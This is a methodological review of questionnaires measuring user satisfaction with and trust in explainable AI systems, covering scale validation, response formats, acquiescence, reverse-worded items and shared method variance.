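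The XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) scale is for systems that give a user several explanations over time. It measures learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement across the whole experience. XAI experts judged its items, and a pilot study then tested whether the scale could distinguish between experiences and whether the data supported its structure. It is better suited to a loan officer who has asked a system a series of questions than to one who has read a single reason for a refusal. But Hoffman and colleagues do not include engagement in their definition of explanation satisfaction.

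Silva and colleagues developed a questionnaire on explainability in an experiment where 286 people used different kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, decision trees and confidence scores. They checked the questionnaire's scores against measures of how well people worked with the AI. Neither Hoffman scale had been checked this way when it was first published.

The most useful later evidence on the satisfaction scale comes from ordinary experiments, such as the one on drink-driving predictions by Warren and colleagues. These experiments show that scores can differ between explanations, but not whether the items form one factor or whether people distinguish satisfaction from trust and other impressions.

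*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that satisfaction and understandability ratings measure different things. In the study, 166 people compared two ways of explaining why a review might be fake, one that highlighted words in the review and one that used ordinary language. They said which was better on six qualities, including satisfaction, trust and understandability. Their answers for satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about .99.

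Under the Fornell–Larcker criterion, a common test, two qualities count as distinct only if their correlation is lower than the square root of the share of variance each explains in its own items. For satisfaction that share was .75, so the correlation had to be below about .87, but it was well above that.

Some of this overlap makes sense, because explanation satisfaction is supposed to be a feeling of sufficient understanding. But trust and support for decisions also overlapped strongly with the other qualities. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer. They still analysed the six qualities separately, because each set of items was consistent and earlier work treats the qualities as different. Neither reason shows that these participants could tell the qualities apart.

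The answer options may have made the halo worse. The scale ran from "much better" for one style to "much better" for the other, so someone with a clear favourite could easily pick the same end every time. The overlap might be smaller if people rated one explanation at a time. Still, if a new explanation improves both satisfaction and trust, these may not be two separate benefits.

### Ratings from people who never used the system

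Most of the evidence for the trust questionnaires comes from people who watched or read about an AI. Scharowski and colleagues used videos. McGrath and colleagues used vignettes, as did the study that developed TrustSix, a 30-item trust questionnaire. These methods make it practical to collect hundreds of answers about the same behaviour, which factor analysis requires.

They are a poor match for the XAI trust scale, though, because Hoffman and colleagues meant it for experienced users. In the video study, people took an average of 11 minutes to watch both videos and answer all the questions. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer a few simple questions can guess whether its outputs are "very predictable", but has no experience to draw on when rating whether they like using it to make decisions.

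A scale could look more consistent than it is if the people answering it have little experience with the system. A viewer who knows only that a system worked has little reason to rate its speed, predictability and reliability differently. A loan officer who has used it for a month may have learned that it is fast and predictable but unreliable for self-employed applicants. Experienced users' ratings could therefore separate into several factors, which would make a single average less informative. The 2023 real estate study partly eases this concern because its participants had worked with an AI, but it covered only one low-risk task, and the AI always behaved in a trustworthy way.

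The systems shown in the videos and vignettes were also very easy to tell apart. A questionnaire that can distinguish a chatbot that can correctly state the colour of the sky from one that cannot may still fail to distinguish a loan system that gets 12 of 15 applications right from one that gets 13 right. XAI studies often compare versions of a system that are at least this similar.

People's general tendency to trust machines may also affect these ratings. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, this tendency correlated with trust ratings at .41 to .67 for systems that performed well, but close to zero for systems that performed badly. A bad result seems to have outweighed the tendency more than a good one did. With more use, the system's record might matter more in both cases, but a single vignette cannot test this.

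Finally, trust involves a risk of harm, but a viewer faces none. A person watching a car approach a crosswalk may find the scene risky (the failing car's average risk rating was 89 out of 100), but the risk is to someone else. The videos and vignettes also tested reactions to an AI's behaviour, not to its explanations.

### Do ratings predict performance or reliance?

Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed with an AI's explanations. Results on proxy tasks, in which people guess what the AI will decide instead of making their own decision with its help, did not predict results on real decisions either. Later studies have found similar gaps.

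In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), 380 people set rental prices for six apartments. They made an estimate, saw a recommendation from what they thought was an AI, and chose a final price. Some also saw which features mattered most, or a counterfactual explanation. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final price − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate).

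Someone who starts at $1,000, gets a recommendation of $830 and settles on $881 has moved 70% of the way, so the weight is 0.70. At the end, participants completed the Jian scale.

| Explanation | Trust (out of 7) | Weight of advice to raise the price | Weight of advice to lower the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.01 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Important features | 4.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Counterfactual | 5.10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

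Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance was significantly higher with counterfactual explanations than with none, but only when the advice was to lower the price. This result needs replication because it was one of several comparisons, and the researchers split the data by type of advice after seeing that it mattered. If it holds, a trust questionnaire given at the end would have missed a change in behaviour.

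The more worrying result is that people rated their trust at about 5 out of 7 on average, even though the "AI" was a simple program that raised or lowered each person's own estimate by a random 10% to 20%. People moved about 70% of the way towards its advice. Nobody told them the right price, so they couldn't find out that the advice was worthless. High trust ratings can therefore match heavy reliance even when neither is justified. For a trust rating to be well informed, people need to see how the system's advice turns out, not just use the system.

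Individuals' ratings usually correlate only modestly with their behaviour. In the health advice study, trust scores on TAIGHA correlated at .37 with reliance on the AI's advice, accounting for about 14% of the variation in reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar correlation between stated willingness to rely and behaviour.

Trust ratings predict stated intentions much better. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, agreement with "I can trust the AI assistant" or its equivalent correlated at .81 to .92 with intentions to use the system. But the intention items included "I would follow the system's recommendation", and people answered them minutes after the trust items, about the same imaginary system. Some of the correlation may come from people answering similar questions consistently. McGrath and colleagues also chose the short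 form's items partly for their correlation with intentions, which makes its success in predicting them less impressive. They recommend testing the short form against actual behaviour.

A trust questionnaire can be valid even if its scores correlate only modestly with reliance, because people also act on their own knowledge of a case, how serious a mistake would be and how much effort it takes to check. Researchers who want to know whether explanations improve decisions should therefore measure the decisions.

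### How the evidence compares

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Items and options | Main evidence | Had the raters used the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction scale | Explanation satisfaction | 7 or 8 items, five-point agreement | Small first tests, and differences between explanations in later experiments | Not in the first test of good and bad explanations |
| XAI trust scale | Trust | 8 items, or 7 without wariness, five-point agreement | Good fit for one factor, alpha of .95 | Yes in the 2023 study, no in the larger video study |
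| Jian scale | Trust and distrust | 12 items, seven points from "not at all" to "extremely" | Two factors fit better than one, but not perfectly | Yes in the apartment study, no in the video and vignette studies |
| Short Jian scale | Trust | 3 items, same options as the full scale | Distinguishes good from bad systems and predicts stated intentions | No, vignettes only |
| TAIGHA | Trust and distrust in AI health advice | 10 items, or 4 in the short form | Good fit for two factors, correlation of .37 with reliance | They received its advice in one scenario |

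## What response format should the items have?

Most of the questionnaires compared above use either five agreement options or seven options from "not at all" to "extremely", and few of their developers tested one format against another. Psychologists often skip such tests too. In the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Leonard Simms says that researchers "almost never collect data on the response options" and rely largely on lore. The best experiments on response formats come from surveys about politics, health and social attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings of AI.

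### Five options or seven?

*Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009) found that agreement items worked better with five options than with seven or eleven, even though more options should let people express finer differences. The study used answers from more than 45,000 people in 23 countries, on topics such as immigration and feelings about life. Everyone answered the questions twice, about an hour apart, and randomly assigned groups got different formats the second time.

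This design let Revilla and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in answers came from random error and how much from method effects, which are people's personal ways of using the options. One person may avoid the extremes on every question, for instance, while another picks them freely. They defined three quantities:

- **Reliability** is the share of the variation that is not random error.
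- **Validity** is the share of that reliable part that reflects the attitude and not a method effect.
- **Quality** is reliability × validity, the share of all the variation that reflects the attitude.

| Agreement options | Reliability | Validity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | .717 | .753 | .533 |
| Seven | .716 | .555 | .394 |

These are averages over many questions, so the products are not exact. Seven options did not make answers more random, but they gave people more room to differ in how they used the scale. Going from seven options to eleven made little further difference.

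Method effects also distort correlations. Revilla and colleagues calculate that two attitudes with a true correlation of .40 would show a correlation of .39 with five options and .48 with seven. With five options, the attitudes contribute only .21 and people's response habits add .18, so the total is close to .40 only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

Averaging several items removes much of the random error but not the habits, because a habit affects every item in the same way. Suppose eight items measured a single attitude with the reliability and validity in the table. About 72% of the variation in the average score would reflect the attitude if the items had five options, compared with 53% if they had seven. Cronbach's alpha would be about .95 in both cases, so a researcher who checked only alpha would not notice the difference.

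Malhotra and Krosnick, however, report that seven points are more accurate than three, five or nine on bipolar scales, such as those from "like" to "dislike". Revilla and colleagues think agreement items are different because people must first form a judgement and then translate it into a degree of agreement, and with more options, people differ more in how they translate it. If so, five points are sensible for the Hoffman scales, but cutting every seven-point questionnaire to five would be a mistake.

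### Labels and the midpoint

The comparison between five and seven options is flawed because the five-option items had a label on every option and usually listed the options vertically, while the seven-option items had labels only at the ends and ran horizontally. Revilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate of the effect of labels to predict the quality of fully labelled seven-option items. Predicted quality rose only from .394 to .424, so most of the gap between the two formats would remain.

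That correction is uncertain because some earlier studies found that full labels make answers more reliable, one found no difference, and another found that they make answers less reliable. The correction also doesn't cover the layout. The safest reading is that five labelled options are better than seven options with labels only at the ends.

Labels also have a practical advantage, because everyone who chooses "agree somewhat" has at least read the same words. An unlabeled 5 on a seven-point scale could mean mild agreement to one person and strong agreement to another.

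A neutral midpoint lets people with no leaning answer honestly. Without it, they have to pick a side or skip the item. But people also choose the midpoint of an agreement item for other reasons. Someone may choose "neutral" for "The outputs of the tool are very predictable" because they find the outputs fairly predictable but not very, have seen too few outputs to know, or want to finish quickly. Most researchers should keep the midpoint, but they need to give at least some of these people a better option.

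### Agreement options or options written for the item?

An item-specific format offers the possible judgements themselves as options. Here is the predictability item in both formats:

- **Agreement:** "The outputs of the tool are very predictable." Disagree strongly, disagree somewhat, neutral, agree somewhat, agree strongly.
- **Item-specific:** "How predictable are the tool's outputs?" Not at all, slightly, moderately, very, completely predictable.

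Four loan officers with different views might answer as follows.

| The officer's view | Agreement format | Item-specific format |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs seem random | Disagree strongly | Not at all predictable |
| They are moderately predictable | Neutral or disagree somewhat, or disagree strongly if the officer is sure they are not *very* predictable | Moderately predictable |
| They are completely predictable | Probably agree strongly, but "very" is an understatement | Completely predictable |
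| The officer has seen only one output | Probably neutral | No suitable option, unless the researcher adds one |

The second row shows the main problem. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) point out in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that "strongly" can refer to how extreme an opinion is or to how sure the person is of it. Two officers with the same moderate view could therefore give answers two points apart. Statements with a middling word such as "fairly" are worse. People could disagree with "The tool is fairly reliable" because they think it is unreliable or because they think it is excellent.

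In experiments within the European Social Survey, Saris and colleagues found that agreement items gave answers of much lower quality than item-specific ones. Revilla and colleagues put the advantage of item-specific options at about 20%. The review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* lists several other studies with the same result, although some share authors with these two. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) report in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has adopted item-specific options. Older and smaller studies had mixed results, including a few that slightly favoured agreement options.

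Rewriting an item also exposes its faults. No single set of options fits both "reliable" and "correct all the time", so a researcher who rewrites that Hoffman item has to split it into "How reliable is the tool?" and "How often is it correct?".

Replacing the agreement options with item-specific ones creates a new questionnaire. The good factor results for the XAI trust scale apply to the agreement version, so a researcher who changes the options needs to test the scale again and cannot compare its averages directly with published ones. Item-specific options also take longer to read because they change with every item. They are the better choice for a new questionnaire, but a study meant to build on earlier results with the Hoffman scales has good reason to keep the agreement format.

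### Acquiescence

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. More than a hundred studies have found it, and Saris and colleagues describe three explanations. Some people agree to be polite. Others assume the statement is the researcher's own view and defer to it. Others look for reasons why the statement is true, as people tend to do first, and stop before looking for reasons why it is false. Deference may matter especially in XAI studies, where participants can easily suppose that the researchers built the system and hope to hear it is good.

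The Hoffman scales give little protection against people agreeing with every item, because all but one of the items are positive. Someone who answers "agree somewhat" to everything scores 4.0 for satisfaction and 3.75 for trust. The loan officer in the earlier scoring example, who considered each item separately, also scored 3.75 for trust.

Posten (2022) notes in *Who's a yea-sayer?* that acquiescence can make a product or policy look more popular than it is. The article is about habitual trust and affirmative answers. If trusting people also say yes more readily, a high score on a trust questionnaire would reflect both their attitude to the tool and their tendency to say yes.

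Acquiescence distorts the difference between two groups less than it distorts each group's average, so the difference can be informative even when the averages are not. In an experiment that randomly assigns people to two kinds of explanation, both groups should contain about as many people who tend to agree with any statement, and these people raise both averages by a similar amount.

Researchers can test for acquiescence by giving half the participants a statement and the other half its opposite. Saris and colleagues use the example of doctors "usually" or "rarely" discussing treatment with patients. For the loan system, the statements could be that its outputs are predictable or unpredictable. If 70% agree with the first but only 55% disagree with the second, the gap of 15 percentage points suggests acquiescence but does not prove it, because people do not always treat a negative statement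 as the exact opposite of a positive one.

### Reverse-worded items and the false second factor

Reverse-worded items are meant to cancel out acquiescence. On a scale with four positive and four negative items, someone who agrees somewhat with everything scores 3 after reverse scoring. This keeps people who habitually agree from inflating the average, but a 3 is no better a measure of their opinion of the tool than a 4 would be. The trust scale has only one reverse-worded item, on being wary, so it cancels very little acquiescence.

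Reverse wording can also make one attitude look like two. Suppose people have a single attitude, trust, which accounts for 50% of the variation in each answer. Acquiescence accounts for 10% and random error for the other 40%. The correlations between items would then be:

- two positive items, or two negative items: .50 + .10 = .60
- a positive and a negative item: −.50 + .10 = −.40

The positive items correlate more strongly with each other than with the negative ones, so a factor analysis would suggest two factors. The correlation between the factors would be −.40 / .60, or about −.67. That is close to the correlation of −.70 between trust and distrust in the video study of the Jian scale, even though the items in this example measure only one attitude.

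Researchers have found factors like this in questionnaires on usability and website appearance, and dismissed them because no theory gave a reason to expect two attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues argue that there is such a theory for trust. They cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that trust and distrust are different ways of coping with uncertainty. Trust lets people set bad outcomes aside and take a risk, while distrust makes them focus on those outcomes and protect themselves. The two may also have different causes. For example, a certification label might increase trust, while a low accuracy figure might increase distrust.

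This makes two attitudes plausible, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire detected them. In the Jian scale, all the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, so both explanations predict the same grouping of items. A better test would include positive and negative items for each attitude, such as "I am suspicious of the tool" and "I have no suspicions about the tool" for distrust. Distrust is probably separate from trust if the answers group by attitude, while the second factor is probably an artefact if they group by wording.

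*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuum from distrust, defined as reluctance to use reliable automation, to overtrust, defined as misuse of automation. A person's place on it depends on whether they trust the system as much as it deserves in a given situation. Although the continuum seems to make trust and distrust opposites, it is compatible with a driver having a good deal of both in the same car, because the driver could be at one end on motorways and at the other in city traffic.

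Until someone runs the better test, researchers interested in distrust should ask several questions about it and report their average separately. Researchers who only want to catch careless participants do not need reverse-worded items. Scharowski and colleagues used two items that told people which option to choose, and removed anyone who got them wrong.

### Is the Jian scale biased towards trust?

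Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original version of the Jian scale skews people's answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered.

Acquiescence is unlikely to be the whole cause if researchers average all twelve items. If it adds one point to every answer, the seven trust items raise the total by seven points and the five distrust items, once reversed, lower it by five, so the average rises by 2/12, or 0.17 points. Acquiescence affects separate trust and distrust scores more, because each average would rise by one point.

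The order of the items may also bias the answers. The Jian scale puts all five distrust questions before all seven trust questions, and people may answer neighbouring questions alike or react against the ones they have just read. Randomising the order for each participant would stop any one order from affecting everyone in the same way. Researchers should also keep the direction of the response options constant, since people sometimes favour the options they read first, although experiments have given conflicting results about when this happens.

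If a scale is skewed, an average above the midpoint does not show that people trust a system. The average of about 5 out of 7 in the rental price study, for example, could reflect a biased questionnaire or sincere trust in the program. Comparing two systems on the same questionnaire is safer, unless the ratings are so high that the better system has no room to score higher.

### When people cannot judge

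Some items ask for information that the participant does not have. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark et al., 2021) studied this with questionnaires on trust in robots. Participants read about a robot in a fire evacuation and marked several items, including "This robot is principled", as not applicable to that robot or to robots in general. In a second study, with a humanoid robot that played a game, the frequency of these answers changed, even for items that people had said did not apply to robots in general. Whether an item makes sense to people therefore depends partly on the situation they have in mind.

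Overall trust scores changed little when people could say that an item did not apply, which is reassuring for researchers who have already used questionnaires without that option. But the meaning of a score can change even when the average stays about the same, because some people who rate a robot as neither principled nor unprincipled may think the question makes no sense.

An average can also mislead when one system is harder to judge than another. Suppose 100 people rate how predictable each of two loan systems is, and everyone who cannot judge chooses the midpoint.

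| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People who cannot judge | 40 | 10 |
| Average among people who can | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Average with everyone else at 3 | 3.72 | 3.81 |

System B scores higher overall, even though the people who could judge the systems' predictability rated system A higher. Because people who couldn't judge had to choose the midpoint, the scores mix how predictable the systems seem with how much people know about them.

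Researchers cannot count on participants to volunteer that they don't know. The European Social Survey did not offer "don't know", and interviewers recorded it only if people said it unprompted. Usually fewer than 2% did, though some of the others may also have had no real opinion.

It helps to offer two separate options for users who can't rate an item. "Does not apply" suits an item about whether an explanation shows how accurate the tool is, when the explanation was never meant to show that. "I can't judge yet" suits a user who must rate predictability after seeing one output. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues suggest a similar option for people without enough information. Researchers should place both options to one side of the agreement options, so that nobody mistakes them for a midpoint, and leave them out of the average instead of scoring them as 3.

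Hurried participants can use these options to avoid thinking. The options also leave some items without ratings. If someone rates only the tool's speed and how much they like using it, the average of those two answers does not measure trust. Researchers should decide in advance how many items a person must answer to get a score, and report how often people chose each option for each item. If 40% of participants cannot judge whether a tool is reliable, that may be more useful to know than the average rating from the other 60%.

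### Treating the answers as numbers

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes Likert-type ratings as ordinal, which means that the options have an order but not necessarily equal distances between them. The step from "neutral" to "agree somewhat" may represent a smaller change in trust than the step from "agree somewhat" to "agree strongly", but an average treats the steps as equal.

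With a single item, the result can depend on this assumption. Suppose everyone in group A answers 4, while half of group B answers 5 and half answers 2. Group A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.5. But if "agree strongly" reflects enough extra trust to be scored as 8 instead of 5, group B's average becomes 5.0. We can't tell from the answers which scoring is right. A rank-based test would find no tendency for either group to give higher ratings, since half of group B is above everyone in group A and half is below.

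For single items, researchers should therefore report how many people chose each option, and use rank tests or ordinal regression, which models the chance of choosing each option or a higher one. The same caution applies to factor analysis because it also works with separate items. Polychoric correlations estimate how closely the continuous attitudes behind two ordinal answers are related. Ordinary correlations are calculated from the answers themselves, so they are affected by any information lost in reducing attitudes to five options.

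A score from several items is easier to treat as interval data than a rating on one item. Eight five-point items have 33 possible totals, and unequal steps on one item matter less when that item is only an eighth of the score. Averages and the usual tests are reasonable if the items measure one attitude and the scores are not bunched at one end. A rank test is an easy way to check the results. The Jian scores in the video study did not meet the assumptions of analysis of variance, so Scharowski and colleagues repeated the comparisons with rank tests and reached the same conclusions.

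Researchers sometimes convert five-point scores to seven points so that they can compare studies. The usual formula stretches the scale evenly:

seven-point score = 1 + (five-point score − 1) × 6/4.

In the code review study, people who saw no explanations rated their trust an average of 3.41 out of 5, which converts to 4.6 out of 7. In the rental price study, where the program gave random advice, people who saw no explanations averaged 5.01 out of 7 on the Jian scale. The conversion seems to show that people trusted the random advice more than a working code reviewer.

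But the formula only makes the ends of the two scales match. It can't make "neutral" mean the same as halfway between "not at all" and "extremely", or remove the extra method effects that seven options may bring. The two studies also asked different questions. To link two formats, researchers would need to give both to similar people who had used the same system. Without such a study, comparing each study's effect of explanations, divided by the standard deviation of its ratings, is safer than comparing the average ratings.

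## Should satisfaction and trust items share one format?

Hoffman and colleagues put both scales in the same five-point agreement format, saying that it conforms to "psychometric standards" and will "presumably" make rating easier, but they cite no evidence for either reason. The main objection is that a shared format may lead people to answer both questionnaires similarly, which would make satisfaction and trust seem more closely related than they are.

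### Standards, effort and mistakes

Psychometric standards justify using one format within a scale, but not across two different scales. The eight trust items came from questionnaires with incompatible formats. Schaefer's used percentages of the time, and Hoffman and colleagues could not find out what format Madsen and Gregor had used. A rating of 6 out of 7 can't sensibly be averaged with 80% of the time, so the trust items needed a common format. But that format could have had seven options while the satisfaction scale kept its five.

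A shared format plausibly makes rating easier, because someone who has just answered seven satisfaction items already knows the options when they reach the trust items. The best test would be to give people both scales in matching or different formats and record their time, mistakes and effort.

The closest evidence comes from *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* (Robie, Meade and colleagues, 2022), in which 1,198 students answered a 60-item personality questionnaire with five agreement options. For some students, the options always ran in the same direction. For others, the direction changed at random from item to item, and a final group saw the options in a completely random order on each item. The students then rated how much mental effort the questionnaire took and how tired it made them. These ratings and the average personality scores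 differed little, if at all, between the groups, but the completely random order did affect several measures of careless answering.

If repeated changes of direction have so little effect on effort, one change of format between two short scales probably adds little effort for participants. But the students saw only one item per page, which may have made them look at the options each time. In a grid with labels only at the top, participants can more easily keep ticking the same column without noticing that its meaning has changed.

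The order of response options may also affect extreme scores more than averages. *Testing the Impact of Variations in Administration on the Kessler Psychological Distress Scale* found no evidence that option order changed total scores on a distress questionnaire, but very high scores were about 41% less common when the options ran in ascending order (confidence interval from 65% less common to no difference).

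It is sensible to order the answer options in the same direction for satisfaction and trust, even if other parts of the format differ. The satisfaction options start with "I agree strongly" on the left, while the cruise control questions that most of the trust items are based on start with answers such as "I do not trust it at all". A participant who kept ticking the left-hand column would report complete satisfaction and then no trust. Reversing one set of options solves this without changing their number or wording.

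Using one format also makes scoring simpler, because both averages run from 1 to 5. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* used six options for ratings of AI systems, five for satisfaction, and seven for trust and distrust. Low numbers meant agreement, so readers also have to remember that an average distrust rating of 4.05 indicates more distrust than one of 4.31.

The disadvantage of a shared format is that researchers may compare averages that only look comparable. If users average 4.1 for satisfaction and 3.6 for trust, they aren't necessarily more satisfied than trusting, because it is harder to agree that a tool is correct all the time than that an explanation has sufficient detail.

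### What changed in Cahour and Forzy's questions

The 2018 preprint includes four questions from Cahour and Forzy's cruise control study, adapted to refer to a "tool". Each question has a seven-point scale labeled only at the ends. Hoffman and colleagues turned these questions into five statements that respondents rate by level of agreement.

| Question | Ends of the seven-point scale | Agreement version |
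|---|---|---|
| How confident are you in the tool, and do you have a feeling of trust in it? | Do not trust it at all / trust it completely | I am confident in it and feel that it works well |
| Are its actions predictable? | Not at all / completely predictable | Its outputs are very predictable |
| Is it reliable, and do you think it is safe? | Not at all / completely safe | It is very reliable and correct all the time; I feel safe that I will get the right answers (two items) |
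| Is it efficient at what it does? | Not at all / completely efficient | It is efficient in that it works very quickly |

The most important change is from item-specific options to agreement with a statement that already sets a level, such as "very predictable". This changes the question, so the same opinion can fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. A loan officer who has seen the system get 12 of 15 applications right might give it 5 out of 7 for safety but disagree somewhat that it is correct all the time, which scores 2 out of 5.

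The conversion also removed the word "trust", which was in the first cruise control question but is in none of the eight items on the XAI trust scale. In 2018, the only item on either scale that mentioned trust was on the satisfaction scale. Items about confidence and reliability may still measure trust well, but researchers who want people's own overall judgement could add an item such as "I can trust the tool" and report it separately.

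It is unclear how far the conversion departed from the original. The preprint describes the original options as running from "I agree completely" to "I do not agree at all", but the questions printed just below have different endpoints. Hoffman and colleagues changed the options only modestly if the description is right, but effectively wrote a new questionnaire if the printed questions are right.

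### How a shared method creates a correlation

Shared method variance is correlation between two scores that comes from how researchers measured them. Acquiescence, for example, raises both satisfaction and trust scores.

Suppose 60% of the variation in each score reflects the attitude, 20% reflects the method and 20% is random error. If these parts are independent of each other, then:

observed correlation = 0.6 × true correlation + 0.2 × correlation between the two methods' effects.

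The last correlation is 0 if the methods are entirely separate and 1 if people's habits affect both scores in the same way.

| True correlation between satisfaction and trust | Observed with separate methods | Observed with a shared method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

When satisfaction and trust are unrelated, the shared method alone produces a correlation of 0.20, which would be statistically significant in a study of 200 people. When the true correlation is 0.5, the method and error in each score dilute it to 0.30, but the shared method adds 0.20, so the observed correlation happens to equal the true one. When the true correlation is 0.8, the shared method adds less than the dilution removes, so the observed correlation is too low.

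Lance and colleagues (2010) estimated that method accounts for 18% of the variation in organisational research and that measurement error almost completely offsets the resulting inflation of correlations. *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006) argues that the belief that a shared method automatically inflates correlations has become an urban legend.

Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, distinguish method variance from method bias, which occurs only when method variance is large enough to cause a wrong conclusion. They cite a simulation by Fuller and colleagues in which method had to account for more than 60% of the variation before it inflated correlations between scales of typical reliability. They also reviewed 1,710 human resource management studies and found that tests for method bias rarely detected a problem.

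In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) are much more worried about this bias. Averaging seven earlier reviews, they attribute 41% of the variation to the attitude or other trait being measured, 24% to method and 33% to random error. They also argue that the most popular tests for method bias are too weak to show that it is absent.

The sceptics are right that a shared method does not always inflate a correlation. But researchers cannot count on the cancellation, because it depends on the true correlation, which they are trying to find out. The 60% threshold also cannot apply to every case, since in the example a method share of 20% is enough to create a correlation between unrelated attitudes.

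Longer questionnaires can make the problem worse, because they reduce random error but not the effect of answering habits. Suppose extra items cut random error from 20% to 5% of each score's variance, while attitude and answering habits still contribute in a ratio of three to one. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.59, and a true correlation of zero as 0.24.

Using the same format for both scales can matter a lot if researchers want to test whether satisfied users trust a system more, as Hoffman and colleagues' model predicts. If they randomly assign people to two kinds of explanation and compare average trust, the format of the satisfaction scale doesn't affect the comparison.

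Using a shared format may also matter for claims that an explanation increases trust more among some users than others. Bozionelos and Simmering cite simulations in which shared method variance could not produce such interaction effects. *Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026) disputes this, so researchers should not assume that these effects are free of method bias.

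### How much of the problem is the format?

The satisfaction and trust scales share more than a response format. The same person usually answers both, in the same mood and a few minutes apart, and almost all the Hoffman items are positively worded. Giving the trust scale seven options would not remove these similarities.

The best direct evidence suggests that format matters little. *Item Format Method Variance* describes three experiments by Spector and Ashley Nixon in which employees rated stressors at work and their effects. Some versions asked how much people agreed with a statement, and others asked how often something happened. In the third experiment, Spector and Nixon randomly assigned people to rate stressors and effects in the same format or in different ones. Using the same format did not increase the correlations between stressors and effects and, if anything, reduced them. The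 full study, *How Often Do I Agree* (2019), used agreement and frequency formats throughout, so it did not test whether five or seven options makes a difference.

The number of options may matter more. Podsakoff and colleagues report an earlier analysis in which the estimated relationship between helpful behaviour at work and performance evaluations was 39% larger in studies that used the same number of options for both measures. A correlation of 0.36 with different numbers of options would become 0.50 with the same number. But the analysis compared existing studies, which may have differed in other ways. It found no support for the claim that using the same type of format, such as agreement for both, strengthens relationships.

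Placing items next to each other may matter as much as giving them the same format. In an experiment that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, items about unrelated subjects correlated at 0.09 when adjacent and 0.04 when six items apart. For related items worded in the same direction, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.35. Researchers who worry about shared method variance should therefore consider item order before redesigning the response options.

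Making the task easier may also have a downside. Podsakoff and colleagues argue that people who see the same options repeatedly may think less about each item and give less varied answers. That could explain the result for the number of options, but Spector and Nixon's experiments found no sign of it. On current evidence, it is reasonable to use a shared format for convenience, and changing the format is unlikely to remove most of the shared method variance.

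### When the questions themselves overlap

Satisfaction and trust ratings can also correlate because the two scales have similar items. The 2018 satisfaction scale has items on whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is and whether it helps the user judge when to trust it. The trust scale covers whether the tool is reliable and gives the right answers.

Satisfaction and trust items measure different things. An explanation might show clearly that a loan system is wrong on half of all applications from self-employed people. A loan officer should then agree with the satisfaction item that the explanation shows how accurate the system is, but disagree with the trust item that the system is correct all the time. Someone answering quickly, however, could treat both items as questions about whether the system is accurate.

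Even one misplaced item can make satisfaction and trust scores correlate. Suppose satisfaction and trust are unrelated, but people treat the satisfaction item about when to trust the tool as a question about whether they trust it. If that item correlates at 0.6 with the trust score, and the other seven satisfaction items correlate with each other at 0.43, the two scale scores will correlate at about 0.12. Dropping the item, as *Measures for explainable AI* did, would prevent this, but changing the number of response options would not. Researchers can check how much the remaining item about accuracy affects the correlation by calculating it with and without that item.

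*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* illustrates how satisfaction and trust items can have different formats but similar content. In the study, 196 people judged image-recognition systems. About half saw only accuracy figures, and the rest also saw a visual explanation of which images the system was uncertain about. Participants then rated their satisfaction, trust and distrust. The researchers had reworded the trust questionnaire to be about the explanation instead of the AI system, with items such as "This explanation is reliable" and "I can trust this explanation". One satisfaction item was also about trust, specifically whether the explanation showed how trustworthy the system was.

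These scores could correlate strongly just because people who like an explanation also think it is reliable, so a strong correlation would not show that satisfying explanations make people trust the AI. The study mainly compared the two groups, and neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between them. Researchers who want to relate satisfaction to trust should use one scale to ask about the explanation and the other to ask about the system.

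### Remedies and their costs

Brannick, Chan and colleagues, in *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, conclude that most remedies for method variance have some use, but none can prevent researchers from drawing faulty conclusions. The right remedy depends on which kind of similarity is the problem.

**Separating the scales in time** makes it harder for people to remember their earlier answers and stay consistent with them. In Podsakoff and colleagues' review, correlations between two positive measures were about 21% larger when people answered both at the same time. In earlier research, delays of three weeks to a month made an appreciable difference, but a delay of an hour did not. Long delays cause people to drop out, and opinions may change in the meantime. If people keep using the AI during the delay, a weaker correlation could reflect what they have learned about it.

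An unrelated task between the scales might be an easier alternative. In an experiment by Rubenstein and colleagues, a 7.5-minute task reduced all four correlations between attitudes as much as a two-week gap or different sources did. A five-minute task did not achieve this for any of the 39 relationships tested, and a ten-minute task did so for fewer than the 7.5-minute task. The idea is promising but needs replication, because it is unclear why a longer task would work less well, or why a few minutes would help if an hour does not.

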